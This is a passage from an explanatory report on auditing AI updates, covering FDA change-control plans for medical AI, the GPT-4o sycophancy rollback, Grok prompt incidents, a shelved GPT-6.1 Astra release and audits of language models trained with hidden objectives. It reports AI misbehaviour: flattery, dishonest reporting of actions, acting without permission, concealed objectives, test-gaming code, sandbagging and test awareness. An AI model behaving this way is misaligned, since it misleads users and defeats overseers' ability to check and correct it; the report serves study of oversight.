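| X-ray software that finds misplaced feeding tubes | Higher sensitivity, and use with more X-ray machines | Detection of collapsed lungs |

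In the first example, the manufacturer retrains the alarm model and finds that it can now predict instability. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer can't advertise the new ability under that plan, however good the model is.

Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too. The plan doesn't cover minor changes that never needed FDA's permission, which the company just records. The manufacturer is the first to judge which rules apply to an update, as carmakers are under UN Regulation 156. If it misjudges and departs from the plan, FDA can seize the device or go to court to stop sales.

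### Retraining software for ventilators

Another of FDA's examples is software that recommends settings for a ventilator, a machine that moves air in and out of a patient's lungs. The settings include the tidal volume (the amount of air in each breath) and the minute volume (the amount per minute). A healthcare worker, not the software, enters the settings.

In FDA's example, the manufacturer had too little data on patients with one condition when FDA authorised the device. Its plan allows it to retrain the model for these patients at individual sites, so that the recommendations vary by no more than a set percentage. FDA leaves the condition and the percentage blank, but expects a real plan to give specific criteria wherever possible.

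Suppose the condition is severe asthma and the limit is 10 percent. The company collects the records of 600 such patients from one hospital. It uses 400 for retraining and keeps the other 200 hidden from the developers for testing. FDA generally prefers test data from other hospitals, but this version is intended only for this hospital.

The company also needs a reference standard, meaning the best available answer for each test patient. Suppose the plan calls for a panel of three specialists to agree on suitable settings, and they choose a minute volume of 6.0 litres for one patient. The software's recommendation must then be between 5.4 and 6.6 litres. The original model recommends 7.0 litres, which is too high, and the retrained model recommends 6.3, which is within the range.

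If the plan requires 95 percent of the 200 test patients to be within the limit, 190 must pass. With the original model 164 pass, and with the retrained one 192 do. In FDA's example, the manufacturer also checks the new recommendations against patients' outcomes and any harm from inaccurate settings, using thresholds fixed in the plan. It should test patients without asthma as well, because retraining for one group can make the model worse for others.

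The company installs the new version at this hospital only. It updates the labelling, which includes the instructions for use, to explain how the model takes local patients into account. The labelling should describe only changes that are already in the installed version. The company then monitors harmful events and the software's performance. FDA asks whether the company has criteria for returning to an earlier version, a step OpenAI took with its chatbot model GPT-4o in April 2025.

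In FDA's second version of this example, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard from the one in its plan. It then needs a new submission, even though the plan lists the change itself. In the asthma example, this would happen if the company couldn't assemble the panel and relied on one specialist instead. The rule is strict, but without it a company with disappointing results could look for a more lenient specialist.

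FDA doesn't review the results before the company releases the update. The company must produce the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years. An inspector could later ask to see:

- the plan, with the version number given in FDA's authorisation letter
- the list of patients whose records went into training and testing, and of people with access to the test data
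- all test results, including failures
- comparisons with the original device and with the previous version
- the labelling and the notices sent to the hospital
- the version installed at each site, and the harmful events reported under each version

These records would show whether the company followed its plan. They wouldn't explain why the model recommends 6.3 litres for a particular patient.

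When the company next applies to FDA about the device, it should summarise the updates it has made. But FDA doesn't intend to reassess whether updates made under the plan were adequate, so an inspection may be the only outside check on the test results.

### Use of the plans so far

Few manufacturers use these plans. Of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7 percent) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis also found that most manufacturers of AI devices weren't using the plans from 2023 to 2025. They called this a "missed opportunity", according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

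One reason may be the time it takes to prepare a plan. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from a forum of medical-device regulators, warns that this extra time can delay a product's launch, and suggests that companies could add the plan later, with their first application to change the device. A company also has to know what it will want to improve and how to test the changes, which is harder before anyone has used the device.

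Outsiders can see much less than an inspector can. FDA recommends that the public summary of each device describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance requirements, but companies can leave out trade secrets. The summaries often lack even basic facts. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that only 77 of the 168 gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 covered race or ethnicity. If a summary doesn't describe the patients in the original test, a reader can't tell whether a retrained version still suits the same kinds of people.

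The IMDRF document, published in August 2026, is meant to bring countries' approaches closer together. But it sets no requirements, and some countries don't accept such plans. A manufacturer may therefore be free to install an update in one country while waiting for permission in another.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment before sale. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". But if a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented for the first assessment don't count as substantial.

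The Act also requires developers of such systems to guard against feedback loops. If the ventilator software learned from the settings staff enter, and staff usually accepted its recommendations, it would mostly be learning from its own output and could become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications. Companies and hospitals must normally keep them for at least six months. These logs would cover the device's daily operation, whereas FDA's guidance concentrates on the company's records of each change. Six months is short for an investigator comparing two yearly releases, who would need logs from both.

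None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due to start in August 2027, but in May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that aren't part of regulated products, such as software for screening job applicants, the new date is 2 December 2027.

### Drifting away from the approved version

*FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the concern that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version FDA reviewed. Software updated through separate releases can also diverge from that version, even if each release passes its tests.

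Suppose the original intensive-care alarm detects 90 percent of unstable patients, and an update passes if its sensitivity is no more than 2 percentage points below that of the previous version. Five updates could each lose 1.5 points:

90 → 88.5 → 87 → 85.5 → 84 → 82.5

All five would pass, but the device would now miss 17.5 percent of unstable patients instead of 10 percent.

Comparing every update with the original device prevents this. The second update would fail, because 87 is 3 points below 90. FDA recommends testing each update against both the original and the most recent version, and in its alarm example it measures the margin from the original.

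An update can change which patients benefit from a device without changing its overall score. For example, a device might be tested on 1,000 unstable patients, 100 of whom have a rare heart condition. The original version detects 810 of the 900 patients without the condition and 90 of the 100 with it. The updated version detects 850 and 50. Both detect 900 in total, so overall sensitivity is still 90 percent, but sensitivity for patients with the condition has fallen from 90 to 50 percent.

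The company can find this only if it tests that group separately. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes such a check in a real update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. Under the update plan, the new model had to meet the same overall targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers also had to confirm that it was no worse than the previous version for particular subgroups. They put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets.

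The law also limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an older device. Under the U.S. Code, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as FDA authorised it, without any changes made under a plan. But FDA explains that if it later clears a new submission that includes those changes, manufacturers can use the changed device for comparison.

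### Test sets that wear out

Updated versions are easiest to compare with the original if the company uses the same test patients every time. But the developers learn something about those patients from each result, and they may end up with a model that works better on them than on other patients.

Repeated attempts also give luck more chances. If an inadequate update has a 5 percent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one of ten such updates passes is

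1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent,

assuming the attempts are independent. Similar models tested on the same patients tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the figure. Developers who adjust each attempt after seeing the last result raise it.

FDA asks companies how they will prevent this if they reuse test data. Its rule on failures lets a company test again if it finds that the cause of a failure was unrelated to the plan. An inspector should therefore ask how many attempts came before the successful one, and why the company discounted them.

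Testing on new patients solves this problem and keeps the test data current with medical practice. But a score of 91 percent on new patients isn't comparable with 90 percent on the old ones, who may have been harder to diagnose. For a fair comparison, the company can run the original model on the new patients too, if it has kept a working copy.

### Monitoring devices in use

Monitoring can catch faults that the tests missed, but only slowly if the harm is rare. Suppose unsuitable ventilator settings seriously harm one in 500 patients with a particular condition, and a hospital treats 100 such patients a year. The hospital would expect one case every five years. If an update doubled the risk, it would expect one every two and a half years, and the staff might not notice the difference for a long time.

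Forty such hospitals running the same version would together expect eight cases a year, or 16 after the update, so the company would probably notice much sooner. If every hospital had its own locally adapted version, the company could still add up the cases but would struggle to tell which versions were at fault. Local versions would also make it harder to follow IMDRF's recommendation that companies monitor the cumulative effect of changes and keep confirming that the evidence supports the device's intended use.

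Devices based on generative AI, such as language models, may need even more monitoring. On 18 August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate them. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper isn't policy and adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own.

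Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that companies must currently re-verify a released device when they change its design, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. The FDA's suggestions include repeating standard tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. The agency is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it will readily do so, because it has been reluctant to make that trade with other devices.

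Lenz thinks predetermined change control plans could help. They would need tests that run on a fixed schedule, since a company can't test a change it doesn't know about.

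## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Unlike a company that retrains a ventilator model under an FDA plan, OpenAI did not have to specify its tests in advance. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published of what went wrong.

OpenAI's second and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the dates. OpenAI began releasing the new version on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the model's written instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about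 tone* (2025) reports that free users got the old version first and paying users followed on 29 April.

The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how it uncritically praised virtually any idea. One Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and recommended investing $30,000 in it.

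Other answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025) describes a test from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT supplied lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

### What OpenAI changed in training

For each update, OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several scoring systems rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

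The April update included several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose a frank answer normally outscores a flattering one by 3 points, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 1.2. The frank answer still leads by 1.8 with any one change and by 0.6 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training starts to reinforce it.

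OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders couldn't check it because they didn't have the weights of either version. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

### Why the launch went ahead

OpenAI also tested the combined model. The results generally looked good on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. They also looked good in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'.

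None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behavior discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but had used them more to track progress than to block releases.

The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length. Some said this one "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, a decision it later described as wrong.

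The trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because it counted some of the same thumbs-up ratings that the new score had trained the model to earn. If people tend to reward flattery, a flattering model will do well on both the score and the trial. The trial also measured which answers people preferred side by side and how much they used ChatGPT, but flattery could improve those figures too. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may be pleased at first and regret relying on that praise only after spending money on the plan.

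OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It said that in future it would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

### Why comparing the weights doesn't help much

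An engineer who compares two versions of a ladder diagram can see that a guard contact is missing. If OpenAI's staff had compared the two versions of GPT-4o in the same way, they would have seen a huge list of numbers that had changed slightly.

The length of such a list depends on the kind of training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage. Counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change, supervised fine-tuning left 6 to 15 percent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96 percent.

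Part of the reason is rounding. Models often store each weight in a format with few digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a single adjustment must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in this format. A weight of 0.5 would have to move by about 0.002. Training adjusts nearly all the weights, but most adjustments in reinforcement learning are smaller than that. They add up in a more precise copy kept during training, so they may still show up later.

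Even the shorter lists are far too long to read. In one model with eight billion weights, reinforcement learning changed 18.6 percent of them, or about 1.5 billion. At 500 numbers to a page, the list would fill about three million pages. The changes were also spread across almost all the model's layers, so a reader couldn't focus on one part.

The list identifies which weights mattered. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training but allowed only those weights to change, they got a nearly identical model. But knowing that a weight in the twentieth layer rose from 0.031 to 0.032 doesn't help anyone predict whether the model will praise a bad business plan.

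### Comparing answers instead

The simplest substitute is to run a fixed set of tests on every version. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that does this for programs that classify text. It stores the test set with a hash so that a developer can confirm that each version was tested on the same questions. OpenAI uses such tests too. According to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company checked that a 2026 model resisted the tricks that had got past earlier safeguards, and compared the model with an earlier one in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

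Fixed tests find only the problems that somebody thought to test for, which is why they missed GPT-4o's flattery. Researchers have therefore tried collecting ordinary answers from the old and new versions of a model and looking for any consistent difference.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a later preview. One of their methods worked as follows:

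1. Both versions answered the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model described how each pair of answers differed.
3. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group as a claim, such as that the preview used more tables.
4. Another language model judged whether each claim held for the two versions' answers to 500 new prompts.

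The method found differences that Google hadn't documented. The preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version was more conversational. The researchers then counted directly and found that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 percent, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2 to 11.1 percent.

The researchers also tested the method on models whose differences they already knew. It detected that one model had learned to give risky financial advice, although the harmful advice appeared in response to only 3.4 percent of the new prompts. Somebody who tried 20 such prompts by hand would have had about an even chance of seeing none of it.

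Another model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and the method missed this. It found instead that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, a real change but only a side effect of the retraining. The researchers later found that the model had never stated its assumption in response to any of the prompts they used. Comparing answers can't expose a difference that doesn't affect them, which also matters to anyone searching for an objective that someone has deliberately planted in a model.

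The form of the answers also affects what an audit finds. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts in a model by altering its weights directly. The model's yes-or-no answers to a standard personality test barely changed. But when the original and edited models wrote full answers, the edited one often drifted off the subject to the politics of Belarus, Albania or the Soviet Union. Some of the edits had concerned places such as Albania's capital. The edited model was also more likely to justify harm.

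Pope and colleagues had one language model propose differences between the versions. Another model then had to use each difference to tell which version had written an answer, without seeing any label. On prompts about personality, an average of 41 of 135 proposed differences passed this test. For a different model, which had been trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 passed, so the method doesn't always find differences.

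GPT-4o's flattery was probably easier to find than a hidden assumption, because it appeared in ordinary conversations. A blind comparison might have given the testers a figure to support their vague unease, such as a doubling in the share of answers that praised the user's idea. Somebody at OpenAI would still have had to decide that this was a fault, even though the users in the trial seemed to like it.

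### Comparing features inside the models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests that comparing the internal workings of the old and new versions could hypothetically have flagged the GPT-4o update before its release. The method looks for features, which are patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour.

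The researchers gave two models the same text and recorded 100 million matching pairs of activity patterns. They then trained a third program, a crosscoder, to rebuild both models' activity from a dictionary of 131,072 features. The models shared most of the dictionary, but the researchers reserved a small part for features that only one model could use.

When researchers compared Meta's Llama with Alibaba's Qwen, one of the features they found only in Qwen concerned agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. When the researchers strengthened the feature, Qwen produced propaganda, and when they suppressed it, the answer became more truthful. The same changes had almost no effect on Llama. These experiments are better evidence than the feature's label alone, because they show that the feature influences what Qwen writes.

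The method has serious limits for checking what changed in a model. Most features in the reserved parts didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared only in certain training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend it for finding leads that other methods must confirm. It also worked poorly in early experiments that compared a model with a retrained version of itself, which is much closer to the GPT-4o case than comparing Llama with Qwen.

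*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another approach for retrained models. Researchers first build a dictionary of features for the original model. They then adapt it in stages to the new training data and the new model, separately and together. A feature that appears only with both probably came from the retraining. All these methods need access to the weights, so outsiders couldn't have used them on GPT-4o. Kempf and colleagues only needed to send prompts to both versions.

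### Releasing an update gradually

Giving an update to a few users first can also limit the harm from faults the company has missed. Suppose the update gives one user in 100,000 a dangerous answer each week. That is 5,000 people if all 500 million users have the update, and 50 if only 1 percent do.

The company then has to find out about those 50, and some of them may have given the answer a thumbs-up. OpenAI ran a small trial first but did not detect the problem in its measurements, and then completed the full release in only about a day. Its staff recognised the fault after two days of monitoring early use and users' reactions.

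### The system prompt

OpenAI's first repair, on the Sunday night, changed the system prompt, the plain-language instructions that the company places before each conversation. The prompt is roughly comparable to Apollo's erasable memory, and the weights to its core rope. It is quick to change, and changing it does not alter the weights, so a hash of the weights will be the same before and after.

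Outsiders can often get a chatbot to repeat its system prompt, so the prompt was the part of GPT-4o they could inspect. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* pointed readers to a comparison of the prompts and said the change in them might have caused the flattery. In its second account, OpenAI attributed the flattery to training, which nobody outside the company could see.

In February 2025, users got Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to display part of its prompt, an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Anyone who read the instruction could tell what it was for. xAI removed it and said that an employee had added it without approval.

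On 14 May, Grok began mentioning claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning, bypassing the company's review process. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where anyone can see which lines have changed.

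Publishing the prompt didn't prevent the next incident. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted a recent line from the published prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Four days later, the company blamed a change in other code, which had given Grok outdated instructions for 16 hours, including one to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering.

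A reader of the published file might have worried about the line on political correctness, but could hardly have predicted praise for Hitler. The file also couldn't show what other code would add before the text reached the model. To see that, an auditor would need a log of the complete text the model received.

Even the complete text of a prompt would not explain everything a model does. Also in July, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects, though its prompt did not tell it to. xAI explained that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said instead. This behaviour came from the weights, although xAI corrected it with new instructions in the prompt.

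### The release that OpenAI cancelled

In September 2026 OpenAI's tests did stop a release. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* relayed the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI had dropped the plan. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

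GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, says it was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken. She says it was also more likely to continue without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe.

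Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and avoiding "laziness", meaning giving up at an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. A company that measured only how many tasks the model finished might have seen only improvement, much as OpenAI had in its 2025 user trial. This time OpenAI also tested for the behaviour that had got worse, and gave that result more weight than the gains.

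The Mint article gives no scores or pass marks, so readers can't tell how far the model fell short. OpenAI had not found the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to investigate and to keep using the same base model for later versions, with reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from OpenAI's safety report, in which the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

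OpenAI was therefore willing to release a model that had become somewhat worse at one kind of honest reporting. A few such losses in a row could add up, as with the intensive-care alarm. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, similar scores for the two models could hide that the newer one behaves worse in ordinary use.

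## Audits of language models with planted objectives

When auditors find nothing wrong with a language model, they may have missed something. Researchers can test an audit method on a model with a fault they planted. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) describe such an experiment at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked four teams to work out what it was.

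### How the objective got there

During training, developers often score a model's answers with a reward model, another network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a language model can raise its scores by exploiting them. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate.

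The training had three main parts:

1. The model learned about the 52 mistakes from fictional documents, which described them as research findings about reward models.
2. The researchers trained it to exploit 47 of the mistakes in its own answers.
3. They tried to make it confess, and trained it not to.

The model also exploited the other five mistakes, although it had only read about them. This suggests that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, rather than just 47 separate habits. An auditor could therefore have noticed the chocolate and a dozen other odd behaviors and still have missed the objective that explained them.

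### What the four teams found

The teams didn't know what the objective was or how the researchers had trained the model. They had three days to look for worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

The successful teams searched the training data, looked for readable patterns inside the network, and used tricks to get around the model's training not to reveal its objective. One trick was to make the model write the user's next message instead of the assistant's. A chatbot's underlying network can write either side of a conversation, but that training covers what it writes as the assistant, so when writing as the user it may reveal what it would otherwise withhold.

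The training data was an unusually good source because it contained the fictional documents. Anyone who suspected a connection with reward models could search the data for that term and find pages explaining the mistakes one by one.

The fourth team lacked the data as well as the weights, so its failure doesn't show that auditors need the weights. It was also only one team, and may have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

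### Sparse autoencoders

The readable patterns came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a large network's activity into features. The crosscoder that compared Llama with Qwen did this for two models at once.

Translation is necessary because single neurons rarely have a single meaning. Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics. Cooking produces the activity (1, 0), law produces (0, 1), and chess produces (0.7, 0.7). If the neurons' activity is (2.1, 2.1), there are two ways to account for it exactly:

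2.1 × cooking + 2.1 × law = (2.1, 2.1)

3 × chess = (2.1, 2.1)

In a common design, training penalises the autoencoder both for errors in rebuilding the activity and for the total strength of the features it uses. Here both lines rebuild the activity without error, but the strengths add up to 4.2 in the first and 3 in the second, so the autoencoder uses the chess feature. It is called "sparse" because it uses only a few features at a time. This is usually sensible, since most text is about only a few things, but in this example it would label a passage on food-hygiene law "chess".

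The autoencoder learns its features from the network's activity on a large amount of text, without anyone listing the topics beforehand. People or language models then label each feature by reading the passages where it is most active. Each label is a guess about what the feature represents, so an auditor has to test it.

### From a feature to a hidden behaviour

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, follow one search of this kind from beginning to end. Their target was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that they had trained to express scepticism about AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. The auditor was an AI agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The search went as follows:

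1. Software gave the target 50 general questions and recorded the activity in its fiftieth layer.
2. A sparse autoencoder listed the 50 strongest features at each word or part of a word.
3. Another language model discarded the places where the listed features had no common theme, since these were probably noise.
4. The remaining features included AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems.
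5. The agent took these as a lead and questioned the target about AI policy until it showed a bias against regulating AI in particular.

The features gave the agent a topic, but the agent had to question the target to learn its attitude to that topic. The agent found the behaviour in one of 16 attempts without the autoencoder and in eight with it.

But other aids worked better on the same target. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts with each of two methods that only varied how it questioned the target. It succeeded in 14 of 16 with the help of another network, trained to describe a model's internal activity in plain language.

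### AI agents as auditors

An AI agent can repeat an auditing game without remembering the answer, as a person would, so researchers can run it many times to measure how much each tool helps. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports results for an agent that could chat with the model built by Marks and colleagues, search its training data and examine its network. The agent found the planted objective in 13 percent of attempts. In one successful attempt, it saw features inside the network that led it to suspect the model recommended bottled water too often, which was another of the planted habits, and it confirmed this by talking to the model.

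The agent tended to settle on an early theory and stay with it. Anthropic therefore ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 percent. Running more copies can't solve the problem alone. If ten copies work independently and each has a 13 percent chance, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75 percent,

but somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the ten.

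Anthropic found that the internal tools and the search of training data were both key to winning. The researchers developed and tested the agent on the same model, so it may succeed less often on other models.

A different agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. It also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to review.

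Human auditors have since used such agents for real work, with mixed results. After OpenAI's AI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI to investigate. There was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that the agents they used had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

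### Fifty-six altered models

A method that works on one planted objective may fail on another. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made 56 altered versions of Llama 3.3, with 14 different behaviours among them. Some were obvious, such as flattering the user. Others, such as a preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy, appeared only in particular circumstances.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. One set of models was trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. Another set was trained on 40,000 fictional documents describing the behaviour, much like the model that Marks and colleagues had built. At first many of the models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder training used example answers that did not disclose it, and the tougher training also penalised the original disclosures.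 This produced four models for each of the 14 behaviours, or 56 in total.

The AI agent audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for more than 11,000 audits in total. The agent ended each audit with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The table shows some of the average success rates.

| Tools | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper that gives the model unfinished text to continue | 58.0% |
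| Chat, and a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper that writes the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and changes to the network's activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Each helper is another language model that writes a varied batch of prompts and returns all the target's responses. When the agent had to use the same three methods without a helper, it did no better than with ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could give the target unfinished text, it never tried.

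Internal methods raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models trained with documents and the milder training against confession. On models that had the tougher training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders made little difference on average, despite their success with the model that opposed AI regulation.

The agent often had good evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on unsolvable programming problems by writing code that gave only the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for this cheating. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. The changes meant to increase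 honesty did harm in a different way, by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

Internal methods have not consistently beaten questioning. The best results in *AuditBench* came from asking many varied questions, which does not require access to the weights. The experiment did not compare either approach with searching the training data, which had been very useful to both people and agents in the earlier game. A more capable agent might also use the internal tools more effectively than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

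Questioning is not always enough, either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention a 2025 game in which human teams tried to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Teams that could only question the models could not tell which ones were doing this.

Newer methods look promising but have had easier tests. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a method for bringing out hidden behaviour by training a model a little further. The researchers first screened 13 smaller *AuditBench* models. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half its answers to prompts chosen to trigger it, and clearly more often than the unaltered original. Seven passed, and the method worked on all seven. The screening made this a fair test of whether the method can find a behaviour that is present, but it also removed the six models whose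 behaviour was hardest to demonstrate.

### Are planted objectives easier to find?

Auditors ultimately want to find objectives that nobody planted. Success rates from these games indicate how well auditors can do that only if planted objectives are about as hard to find as unplanted ones.

Planted objectives are probably easier to find than ones that nobody planted. The auditors know there is something to find. The researchers also add the objective through brief extra training on one subject, which can change the network in a distinctive way. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such training changes only a small, readable part of the network's internal activity.

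*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* makes use of this by subtracting the original model's weights from the altered model's and keeping only the strongest pattern in the differences. Suppose the training changed four weights by these amounts:

| | From neuron 1 | From neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To neuron 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| To neuron 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Each number in the bottom row is half the one above it, so a single pattern accounts for all four changes. The planted behaviours were concentrated in such patterns. An objective that developed gradually, over months of training on many subjects, might be spread much more widely. There might also be no earlier version of the model without that objective to subtract.

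On the other hand, the planted models were specially trained not to confess, while models have had no such training for most natural faults, such as GPT-4o's flattery. The training also made a large difference in *AuditBench*, where the agent found an average of 51.3 percent of the behaviours in models that were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but only 22.2 percent in those that were trained on conversations and given the tougher version.

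Auditors would probably find a natural objective less often than they found the planted ones in these games if the model conceals it, and perhaps more often if it doesn't. The games are better evidence about which tools to use than about how safe an untested model is.

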